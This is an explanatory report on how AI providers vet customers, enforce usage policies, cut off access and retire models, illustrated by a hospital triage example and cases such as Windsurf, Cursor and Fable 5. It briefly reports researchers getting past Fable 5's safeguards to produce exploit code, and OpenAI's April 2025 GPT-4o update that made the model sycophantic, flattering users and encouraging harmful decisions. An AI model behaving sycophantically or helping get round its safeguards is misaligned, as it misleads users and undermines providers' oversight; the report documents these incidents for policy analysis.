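Companies also use human reviewers. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes a combination of automated systems and human review. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists classifiers, rules, content review, and manual and automated analysis. A human reviewer can weigh context that a classifier misses, but works from much the same evidence. OpenAI seems aware of this limit, because the risks it lists include inadequate human oversight and unclear responsibilities when other companies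 integrate its models. The report also notes that something acceptable in one product may be high-risk in another.

If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may send a warning or slow, limit, suspend or end the customer's access. The customer may reply to a warning by explaining what its product does, which can give the provider information that was never in the traffic. However, the explanation might be false, and the provider needs some reason for suspicion before it sends a warning, which triage summaries don't provide.

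### Customer vetting and tiered access

OpenAI used to require developers to register their applications. Until 25 October 2022, they also had to wait for approval after submitting an application for review. On 9 November 2022, three weeks before it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI dropped registration and said it would monitor for violations with automated and manual methods instead. The change probably spared OpenAI a huge backlog, but OpenAI also lost a list of what its customers were building.

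Such a list wouldn't have shown whether nurses reviewed the triage summaries. But OpenAI would have had the integrator's description of its product and known which company to ask about the nurses.

Since November 2026, OpenAI has required prior approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses, and for services that give third parties direct access to its models, such as routers. When it considers an exception to its rules, OpenAI looks at the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply, so it can learn the purpose before the first request arrives. Companies that only build OpenAI's models into a product don't need approval as intermediaries, so the triage integrator can start work without describing its product to anyone.

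Approving a use doesn't ensure that the customer will follow its conditions. OpenAI says in its principles for national-security partnerships that it won't support high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, without appropriate human judgment. Whether an officer exercised that judgment, like whether a nurse read a note, depends on what happened in the workplace.

Even a perfect identity check on the triage integrator would confirm only that it was the company it claimed to be. Anthropic updated its privacy policy in July 2026 to cover age and identity verification for consumer accounts, but not for the developer platform or other services under commercial agreements, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users*.

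Tiered access lets some customers do more with a model than others. Anthropic, for example, lets customers apply for adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. If Anthropic's classifiers keep interrupting a security firm's work, the firm has a good reason to apply and explain that work. Anthropic can then check who the applicant is and whether its stated purpose is plausible.

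These programmes cover capabilities that could help an attacker. A hospital that depends on accurate summaries has no reason to apply, because it needs no unusual capability and no safeguard blocks its requests. Anthropic could create a similar programme for high-risk recommendations, but it would have to withhold something from customers who did not join, or busy integrators would probably ignore the programme.

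### Audit rights and certification

An auditor could establish whether human review happens as a clause requires by checking nurses' qualifications, comparing the times of approvals and queue changes, and watching a shift. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reserves a right to audit customers in its usage policy, though individual contracts may include one. Anthropic's commercial terms do require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify how they use the service. Under that term, Anthropic might get a document from the integrator, but it couldn't send an auditor into the hospital, because the hospital has no contract with Anthropic.

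To close this gap, Anthropic could require integrators to include a right to audit in their own contracts. Each reseller between the integrator and the hospital would have to do the same. Hospitals might resist, since the auditor would be working near patients and their records. Anthropic would also have to choose which hospitals to visit, and pay for the visits or persuade someone else to.

A less expensive option is for the provider to require an officer of the hospital to sign a statement each year that a qualified person reviews every recommendation. The signature would not prove that the reviews take place, but an officer who risks a penalty for a false statement may well check before signing. Neither usage policy requires such a certificate. A customer accepts the whole policy by agreeing to the provider's terms, and the person who clicks "accept" may be a programmer who has never visited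 the emergency department.

### Enforcement figures

OpenAI has published figures on one campaign to copy its models. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) reports that on 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 accounts sent 16,000 requests designed to extract the models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI then found a related group of more than 15,000 users and stopped their activity by 28 July. It suspended or restricted accounts, tightened its sign-up controls and shared findings with other developers.

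The requests averaged at most four per account, so OpenAI was able to link accounts that had each done very little, but the requests shared a recognisable pattern in their text. A thousand hospitals that failed to review AI recommendations would share no such pattern. The published figures also leave out how many accounts OpenAI suspended rather than restricted, how many users appealed, and how often OpenAI made a mistake.

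Other announcements describe individual cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), for instance, reports that the company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that promoted a fake think tank. Reports like this are useful to investigators, but they can't show how often a provider enforces each rule, because the provider chooses which cases to publish.

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. The report may provide more regular figures, but it may include little about business customers, because OpenAI announced the plan alongside rules on teenagers and violence.

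None of these figures covers companies that used a model for high-stakes work without the required human review. To show how often this happens, a provider would have to publish how many customers it asked about human review and how many failed to show they had it. A count of banned accounts would be misleading, because zero bans could mean that every customer complied or that the provider never asked.

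### Liability clauses or working rules

Critics can argue that a condition the provider doesn't check mainly protects the provider. Anthropic receives the same payment whether or not a nurse reads the summaries. If a patient is harmed, Anthropic can point out that its policy required a review and that the qualified person "remains responsible" for what the hospital decided. The integrator may also have to defend Anthropic in court and pay any judgment. FindLaw, a legal-information site, was also sceptical of OpenAI's October 2025 update, and suggested that the company's products might now offer "a figurative nudge and a wink" with their answers.

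None of the enforcement tools described in the usage policies would detect a missing review, which gives some support to the view that requiring one shifts liability to the customer. But a hospital controls its own staffing, and an AI provider can't supervise every ward. A rule that makes the hospital responsible for its nurses' work may shift liability while also giving the duty to an organization that can carry it out.

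The rules also affect customers who are never inspected. Law firms publish advice on them. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) advises companies that build on Claude to check whether their own terms of use cover conduct that would breach Anthropic's policy. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, from the US law firm Baker Donelson, covers OpenAI's 2025 changes and gives next steps for organisations that deploy AI. Cornelißen adds that once a rule is explicit, a company's customers or its own legal department can hold the company to it. For example, a hospital's purchasing manager could ask the triage integrator how its product provides for qualified review, and refuse to buy it if the integrator had no answer.

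Law-firm articles are good evidence that lawyers have noticed the rules, but much weaker evidence that hospitals have changed how they work. A rule's effect probably depends on how specific it is. A manager could easily overlook a reference to "healthcare decisions", as in Anthropic's 2024 announcement, but a line that names triage would be harder to miss.

Specific rules also make it easier to act on a complaint. Suppose a nurse told Anthropic that the software was reordering the queue with nobody reviewing it. Anthropic could demand an explanation from the integrator for the missing review alone, without proving that a bad summary had made a patient wait too long. But the nurse would have to know that the software used Claude to complain to Anthropic in the first place.

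## What happens when a provider cuts off a customer?

If the triage integrator couldn't explain the missing review, Anthropic could end its access to Claude. The hospitals' software would receive an error instead of each summary, and the integrator's code would determine what happened next. It might switch to another company's model, or display a message instructing the nurse to sort the queue by hand. A badly written program might treat the missing summary as one that doesn't mention chest pain, and leave the patient at the back of the queue.

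### What a provider can switch off

| What the provider blocks | What stops | What may keep working |
|---|---|---|
| One end user's identifier | That user's requests | The product for everyone else |
| One API key | Whatever software uses the key | The customer's other keys |
| Most of a customer's capacity | Requests above the new limit | A small amount of traffic |
| A customer's account | All its direct requests | Its access through a cloud host or router |
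| A country or type of owner | Accounts the provider can match to it | Accounts whose location or owner it doesn't know |
| A model | Every request that names the model | The provider's other models |
| A cloud listing | Use through that cloud host | Direct sales and other hosts |

When a customer uses a model through a cloud host, the host usually has to block access. On a closed network, such as the one at issue in Anthropic's defence dispute, the provider may have no technical means of cutting off the customer.

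Contracts usually treat suspension differently from termination. Anthropic can suspend a customer over a suspected policy violation, but its 2025 commercial terms also let it end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately if the law prevents it from serving the customer. By comparison, OpenAI usually gives six months' notice when it retires a generally available model, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026).

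Large integrators often negotiate their own terms, and they may promise their customers more notice than they get from their provider. If the triage integrator owed its hospitals 90 days' notice and its provider owed it only 30, a cutoff would force it to find another model or break its promise.

### Windsurf and the reported sale to OpenAI

Windsurf makes a coding tool that offers models from several companies. In early June 2025, days after Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, Anthropic cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for three Claude models. Windsurf's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) says the company had less than a week's notice.

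Windsurf could still get some Claude capacity from other hosts, but not enough to meet demand. It removed direct access to Claude for free and trial users, who could continue using it only with their own Anthropic keys. It also discounted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to draw users away from Claude. The American Bazaar (2025) reported that Anthropic had already kept Windsurf from offering Claude 4 directly on launch day, while rival tools such as Cursor seemed to have it.

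Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, openly explained why the company cut off Windsurf, saying it would be odd "to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also said Anthropic was short of computing power. Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity, and that Anthropic's actions would harm other companies too.

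OpenAI's purchase then fell through, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought Windsurf in mid-July. By 16 July, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. The timing supports Kaplan's account that ownership was the main problem, since a computing shortage would probably not have ended the same week.

### Anthropic's bar on Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic already refused to sell in China. In September 2025, it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where it doesn't offer its services. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to develop competing models.

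To apply the rule, Anthropic has to know who owns its customers. Suppose a Beijing company owns 80% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of an integrator. Multiplying the two shares gives 48%, which is below the limit, yet the Beijing company controls both businesses. Anthropic couldn't learn this from the integrator's prompts. It would have to search company registers or ask the integrator, and for a customer on Bedrock it might first have to get the customer's name from AWS.

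An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic was therefore willing to give up substantial revenue to enforce its limits, although the rule may also slow some of its competitors.

### A toy maker and a military unit

In November 2025, the US consumer group PIRG published tests of toys that use AI to talk to children. FoloToy's teddy bear, Kumma, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual topics. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, and FoloToy stopped selling its toys while it reviewed their safety. Kumma was back on sale before the end of the month, reportedly with newer OpenAI models.

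OpenAI presumably received the conversations as they happened, unless FoloToy accessed the model through another channel, and OpenAI's classifiers could have scored them. But a question about matches can be harmless from an adult, and the classifiers may have had no data showing that the question came from a child's toy, which PIRG knew because it had bought the bear.

Microsoft's case mainly concerned cloud storage but also involved AI services. In August 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft had said in May that it found no evidence of the Israeli military using its technology to harm people in Gaza. It opened a new review after the report, and on 25 September it disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's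 defence ministry.

Microsoft said it hadn't read the customer's content. It had checked its own business records, including accounts and internal messages, and found support for parts of the report, such as how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands. The information about the customer's purpose therefore came from the journalists, and Microsoft's records helped to corroborate it. According to the Guardian, the unit moved the data out of Azure within days of the August report and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

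### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after launching Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for every customer, while its other models stayed available.

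Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it cut off Americans too because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time. Nationality is hard to check for API customers. To serve only Americans through the triage software, Anthropic would need to know the nationality of the nurse at the desk, but the nurse's identifier is designed to conceal who they are. The integrator probably wouldn't know the nurse's nationality either. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for assessing users' nationality.

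The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. In its tests, every model could reproduce the exploit code. This is a strong argument if the tests are right, but Anthropic ran them itself and had an interest in getting its product back on sale. Anthropic also said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

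On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. AWS, Google and Microsoft customers waited longer.

By the time customers regained access, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. A software firm whose tests had passed on 11 June could therefore have some of its requests sent to Opus 4.8 instead.

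### Cursor and the deadline of 12 November

Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also owns OpenAI's competitor xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding tool Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end its contract to supply Cursor with models, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, which it said was the maximum the contract provided. During that time, Cursor could keep using the OpenAI models it already had but would get no new ones, including Astra, then OpenAI's forthcoming flagship.

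OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. It cited its experience with Twitter, which it said had broken a contract after Musk bought it, and Musk's court testimony that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), Musk had admitted that xAI trained its models on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI was acting on what it expected from Cursor's new owner, and none of this was evidence that Cursor itself had broken a rule.

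Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform as "neutral infrastructure", according to *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) in The Indian Express. The market research firm IDC also saw a competitive side to the decision, arguing in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that it made access to models a means of competing and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. Contractual and competitive concerns could both explain the decision, because a rival that trains on a provider's outputs raises both.

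On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access to its existing models without setting a new cutoff date, so the tool never lost them. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX to supply models for the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, which OpenAI had planned to withhold.

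OpenAI says the agreement strengthens protections on how its models and their outputs can be used, and that technical progress by both companies made the agreement possible. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). They also haven't explained what the protections are. If OpenAI can now detect or prevent training on its outputs, its August objection is much weaker. Otherwise, it is mostly relying on new promises from a company whose promises it said it couldn't trust.

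### What the cases have in common

| Case | How the provider learned the facts | Notice | What stayed available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, June 2025 | Press reports of a sale | Under a week | Other hosts and users' own keys | Direct access to a newer model by mid-July |
| Chinese-controlled companies, September 2025 | Ownership, which Anthropic has to look up | General announcement | Other companies' models | Apparently still in force |
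| Israeli military unit, September 2025 | Journalists, then Microsoft's business records | None made public | The ministry's other Microsoft services | The unit reportedly moved its data |
| FoloToy, November 2025 | A consumer group's tests | None reported | Other companies' models | Toy back on sale within weeks |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Government order, after a report by Amazon researchers | None | Anthropic's other models | Fable back after 19 days |
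| Cursor, August 2026 | Change of owner, past dealings and court testimony | 76 days, then an extension | Existing models; users' own keys planned as a fallback | New agreement on 2 December |

The provider did not say in any of the six cases that its own monitoring had started the process. Monitoring does catch some misuse, such as the 2025 espionage campaign and the attempt to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning, but in those cases the attackers' requests formed a pattern. The six cases here depended on facts that requests rarely contain, such as who owns a company or where it has put a model.

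Six well-known cases can't show how often each source leads to a cut-off. When a provider's software spots a violation and the provider suspends a small firm, neither company has much reason to announce it, so cases that begin with journalists or a famous takeover are bound to be overrepresented.

Providers cut off customers for different reasons. The stated reason for cutting off FoloToy was safety, while a legal order forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Microsoft said it doesn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Competition was an explicit reason in the Windsurf case and part of Anthropic's argument about Chinese companies. None of the six providers' decisions was based on a customer's failure to have a person review high-stakes work, though a provider's usage policy may require that review.

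What a provider knows about its customers also affects how narrowly it can cut off service. Microsoft could disable certain subscriptions and leave the ministry's other services running because it knew which subscriptions were involved. Anthropic couldn't separate Americans from everyone else, so it cut off everyone.

### How customers get around a cut-off

A customer that already uses several models can often move its work quickly. Truell said OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, and an Anthropic co-founder promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. The threat to withdraw OpenAI's models was therefore weaker than it would have been against a product built on one model. But some of Cursor's users could still depend on OpenAI. If one developer in 20 used only OpenAI's models, the withdrawal would affect about 5% of Cursor's traffic but all of those developers'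 use.

Customers can also get the models through another channel. Cursor's users could have kept using OpenAI's models by supplying their own OpenAI keys or going through Microsoft Azure or Amazon Bedrock, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Their own keys would not have worked for everything, because several of Cursor's convenient features depend on models supplied through Cursor, according to Popular AI's *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (2026).

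These alternatives would have changed what OpenAI could see. A developer with their own key has their own account, so OpenAI might learn more about who was using its models than it did when Cursor paid for everyone. OpenAI would see less of a developer's use if they moved to Bedrock, because AWS stores only flagged traffic for OpenAI's models. Either way, the models' answers could still pass through software owned by SpaceX, the company OpenAI said it didn't trust.

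The provider loses revenue too. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's unconfirmed suggestion that OpenAI gave way partly because it wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public. The same article says that Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity. That may help explain why Anthropic kept supplying a coding tool owned by one competitor after cutting off a tool that another competitor planned to buy.

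### Can a provider judge the harm?

Before it cuts off a customer, a provider has to weigh the harm of letting the use continue against the harm of stopping it suddenly. Suppose continued use does harm *h* each day, and *n* days' notice would prevent harm *H* by giving people time to prepare. Notice is then worthwhile if

n × h < H

When a hacker has opened an account to attack a bank, *h* is large and *H* is almost zero, so the provider should cut off access at once. In a dispute over ownership, *h* is usually small, so even a modest *H* justifies a long notice period. OpenAI's plan for Cursor roughly fits this reasoning, because it kept existing models available for 76 days and withheld only newer ones. Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf is harder to justify this way, unless other customers badly needed the computing power.

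A provider can often estimate *h* from requests or a complaint, but it has little evidence about *H*. The customer's bill is a poor guide to *H* because it reflects the volume of text. At a hypothetical $10 per million tokens, 2,000 triage requests a day of 500 tokens each would cost the integrator only $10 a day.

A provider can get some of the missing information by giving notice before a cutoff. OpenAI's August announcement prompted Truell to say how much of Cursor's traffic used OpenAI's models, and gave developers more than two months to object. A provider could also ask an integrator which of its customers would have difficulty, and extend the deadline for them. This would help the hospitals only if the integrator passed the warning on, and it might not want to tell them that it had broken the provider's rules. A provider wouldn't have time to ask under an order like the one in June.

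In the triage case, leaving the software running and cutting it off could both do a lot of harm. If no one reviews the summaries, a bad one can make a patient wait too long on any day the software runs. If Anthropic stops it on a crowded Saturday evening, nurses who have relied on it for a year may have to prioritise the whole queue themselves. Anthropic might learn from a single complaint that no one reviews the summaries, but it wouldn't know how many hospitals used the software or whether any still practised triage without it.

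## How do version changes and retirements reach customers?

Providers retire old models, partly to free capacity for new ones, so a customer that keeps using the same model will eventually lose access to it, even if it follows every rule. The triage integrator could learn about a change from an email, an error message, or a difference in how the summaries read.

### Snapshots and moving names

An integrator can pin a model by naming a snapshot in its requests, such as "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07", and it then gets the same model until OpenAI retires it. The name "gemini-flash-latest" is an alias, which Google points at a newer model from time to time. An integrator that uses an alias gets improvements without changing its code, but the switch to a newer model may also change how its product behaves.

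Customers can't always tell from a model's name whether the provider will later point it to a different version. In May 2025, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and redirected the dated name of the March preview to it, so customers who had pinned the March version got the May one. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a company using the GPT-5 mini snapshot in production asks whether the snapshot's retirement also ends the undated name "gpt-5-mini". According to OpenAI's list of retirements, it does.

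Even a true snapshot fixes only part of what produces an answer:

| Part of the service | Does pinning a snapshot keep it fixed? |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, until retirement |
| Safety classifiers | No, the provider can update them at any time |
| Routing of flagged requests to another model | No |
| Serving software and hardware | No, and a bug there can change the answers |

Microsoft promises fixed weights and a fixed API for generally available models on Foundry, its AI platform, and says security patches don't affect outputs. It doesn't promise that content filters will stay the same.

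### Notice periods at four companies

Notice periods vary by provider. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and Google's *Gemini deprecations* promises advance notice without giving a minimum.

| Company | Minimum notice | What happens at the end | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, perhaps two weeks for previews | Requests fail | GPT-5: notice on 11 June, shutdown on 11 December |
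| Anthropic | 60 days | Requests fail | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice on 30 September, retired on 30 November |
| Google, Gemini API | None stated | Requests fail or go to a newer model | Gemini 3.7 Flash: deprecated and rerouted on 8 October |
| Microsoft, Foundry | Date usually set at launch, 18 months ahead; reminder 60 days before | Automatic upgrade or failed requests | Two GPT-4o versions: replaced by GPT-5.1 on 31 March |

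OpenAI and Microsoft both allow shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. OpenAI also gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, without explaining why its six-month minimum didn't apply.

Google's schedule has been the hardest to plan around. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August with an introductory price that was supposed to last until the end of the year, and replaced the model eight weeks later. On 18 September, Google said its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would be available until further notice. It deprecated 2.5 Pro on 2 November, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements. From 1 December, requests for 2.5 Pro would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which doesn't accept some of 2.5 Pro's settings, so old software may stop working even though its requests are rerouted.

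A provider may also drop a model from its own products long before removing it from the API. OpenAI planned to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 without changing the API, according to *OpenAI Retires Older GPT Models*, by the consultancy Gend. Eight months later, OpenAI announced that the model's API shutdown would come in January 2027. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from its products in October, but in mid-November its API list still showed no shutdown date for the model.

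Models fine-tuned at OpenAI stop working when their base model does, and existing customers can't create new fine-tuning jobs after 6 January 2027. If the triage integrator had trained a model there on its 5,000 corrected notes, it would eventually lose that model and have to train a replacement elsewhere or do without one.

### Automatic upgrades and resellers' dates

On Microsoft's standard deployments, customers can choose to be upgraded automatically when a new default version appears, only when the old version retires, or never. Under the last option, the software stops working on the retirement date. Customers who reserve capacity always have to switch versions themselves.

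Testing a new model before an upgrade can be awkward. Before Microsoft moved customers from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 in March, GPT-5.1 had not been available on the regional "Standard" deployment type. A hospital that had chosen this type to keep patients' data in one region would have had to test GPT-5.1 on another type, perhaps with invented patient notes.

Cloud hosts and other resellers can set their own retirement dates. Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that Claude Opus 4 would retire on 15 June, but Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* set 1 May as the model's last day on its data platform. DigitalOcean, another cloud company, normally emails customers 14 days before it retires a model, though it may adjust that timing to match a provider's schedule. Google's own channels can differ too. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer asks why one Google page gives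 20 October 2026 and another gives no date.

Integrators then have to pass the warning on to their users. The automation service Make told its users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 would fail until someone chose a new model.

### When another model answers one request

A provider can also switch models for a single request. For example, Claude Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 for flagged topics such as biology. Customers are less likely to notice this than a refusal because they still get a complete answer.

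The fallback is public, so customers know it can happen. The integrator can find out when it has happened only if the response identifies the model that answered and the integrator's software records that information. The hospital would then depend on the integrator to pass the information on.

A triage note about a farm worker exposed to pesticide might conceivably trigger the fallback. The integrator could have tested Fable on thousands of ordinary notes, yet notes about poisonings could be summarised by a model it never tested. A classifier update could also change which notes trigger the fallback, even though the integrator's code still names the same model.

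### How much behaviour changes

The best-known study of changes in a model's behaviour, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The first draft reported that the model's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and that the share of its code that ran exactly as returned fell from 52% to 10%.

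The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the prime-number test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was checking whether the numbers were prime. When Chen and colleagues added composite numbers, accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. Much of the code had failed only because the June version put formatting marks around it.

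The criticism weakens the claim that GPT-4 had become less capable, but the change would still have broken the product of a customer whose software ran the code directly. The study also supports pinning, because it compared two snapshots and a customer that stayed on the March one would have avoided the change.

Pinning a model version wouldn't have helped with the three bugs that Anthropic described in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025). The bugs were in its serving systems and made Claude's answers worse, although the weights were unchanged. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts, affecting 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's tests missed the decline that users were reporting, and its privacy controls limited engineers'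 access to the conversations they needed to examine.

In a 2026 complaint on Google's forum, *Prepaid credits depleted ~10x faster than expected*, a customer described making about 47,800 short classification calls through "gemini-flash-latest". The customer said the alias had moved to Gemini 3.6 Flash around 21 July, which raised token prices about fivefold and added hidden reasoning that they also had to pay for. The price claim is doubtful because, according to Google's release notes, the alias had pointed to Gemini 3.5 Flash since May and 3.6 Flash was cheaper. But the complaint still illustrates how a change of model can affect customers' costs as well as the answers they receive.

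Microsoft's guidance warns of changes that trigger no error, according to a summary by baeke.info (2026). A replacement model may write longer and more hedged summaries, leave out data fields, or call tools in a different order. The triage software would be especially vulnerable because its code looks for certain words. If a new model wrote "possible cardiac symptoms" where the old one wrote "chest pain", the code might leave the patient at the back of the queue, and the provider would see only a successful request.

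### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It praised poor ideas and could encourage harmful decisions. Users posted examples online, and by 27 April OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

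*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI's standard tests had looked good and that people who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. It thought a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the sycophancy, since people may reward an answer that flatters them.

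OpenAI also said it had not fully recognised how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Although it could process every conversation on its own service, it realised how much this use mattered only after a faulty update. The triage integrator's provider would have less information, because patients can't rate the summaries and a nurse who notices a bad one would probably complain to the hospital or the integrator.

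### What a retirement reveals

OpenAI and Anthropic both email customers who are actively using a model they are about to retire. Anthropic also lets customers export their usage by API key and model, so the triage integrator could find old software that still calls a retiring snapshot. Anthropic tells customers on cloud platforms to check which retirement dates apply to them rather than rely on an email.

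If an account is still sending requests to an old snapshot a week before the shutdown, the customer may depend heavily on the snapshot, or a developer may have forgotten about a test program. The provider can't tell which from the number of requests.

Until customers hear that a model is being retired, they can't object or explain how they depend on it. The loudest objections may not come from the users with the most critical needs. VentureBeat reported that individual users campaigned to keep GPT-4o, and that one critic argued their attachment was evidence of a problem because the model was so good at catering to people's preferences. A hospital that doesn't know which model its triage software uses has no reason to join such a campaign.

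OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, and that they should contact its sales team. OpenAI could then learn why a customer needs the old model. However, a small integrator might not be able to afford the capacity, even if its product mattered more than a richer customer's.

### Stability and safety fixes

A hospital has good reason to want a fixed model. Suppose the triage integrator tests a replacement on 500 old notes and finds no summary that omits the main complaint. If the true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of finding none in *n* notes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of roughly

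p ≈ 3 / n = 3 / 500 = 0.6%

At 2,000 notes a day, the new model could still produce up to 12 bad summaries daily. To lower that limit to one, the integrator would have to check 6,000 notes without finding an error, which would take 200 hours at two minutes each. It could do that within 60 days' notice, but not on the day Google reroutes a model.

A model version that doesn't change also keeps its faults. If the sycophantic GPT-4o had been available only as a pinned snapshot, each customer would have had to notice the problem and switch to another version. A newly discovered way around a model's safeguards can be more urgent, since attackers may choose the old version to exploit it. Six months' notice before retirement would then keep that version available to attackers as well as to hospitals.

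Providers can avoid part of this conflict by updating the classifiers around a model instead of its weights. This can stop a new kind of attack without changing most answers, though Fable's updated classifier also blocked more harmless requests. A classifier update can't fix a model that leaves chest pain out of a summary, so the provider has to replace the model or the integrator has to change its prompt or code.

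Running an old model alongside its replacement for longer would help customers with validated systems, but it uses computing capacity. A provider could use less by offering extra time only to customers that describe what they use the model for and how long they need to test a replacement. The triage integrator would then have a reason to tell its provider about the emergency queue before the old model stopped.

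## Who must report AI use or incidents to the model provider by law?

An integrator that told its model provider about its emergency queue to gain testing time would be acting in its own interest. Neither EU law nor any of the main US state laws on advanced AI clearly requires it to tell the provider. These laws do require reports about AI, but customers must send theirs to the seller of the finished product or to a public authority.

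### Roles in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses "provider" for two kinds of company. The provider of a general-purpose AI model develops a model that can do many tasks and puts it on the EU market. The provider of an AI system sells a finished product under its own name. In the triage example, Anthropic would be the model provider, the integrator the system provider, and the hospital the deployer.

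The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, and the Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. The integrator might claim an exemption for preparatory work, but that argument would be about as weak here as under Anthropic's usage policy.

A deployer can also become a system's provider if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, under the amended Article 25, set out in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. If a manager at a hospital with no triage software set up ChatGPT to rank patients, the hospital would become the provider of a high-risk system, and OpenAI would no longer count as that system's provider. After an incident, the hospital would report to the authorities, but the deployer's duty to inform the provider first would not require it to tell OpenAI.

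Companies that modify a model can become model providers too. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at one-third of the computing power used to train the original:

compute used for the modification / compute used for the original model > 1/3

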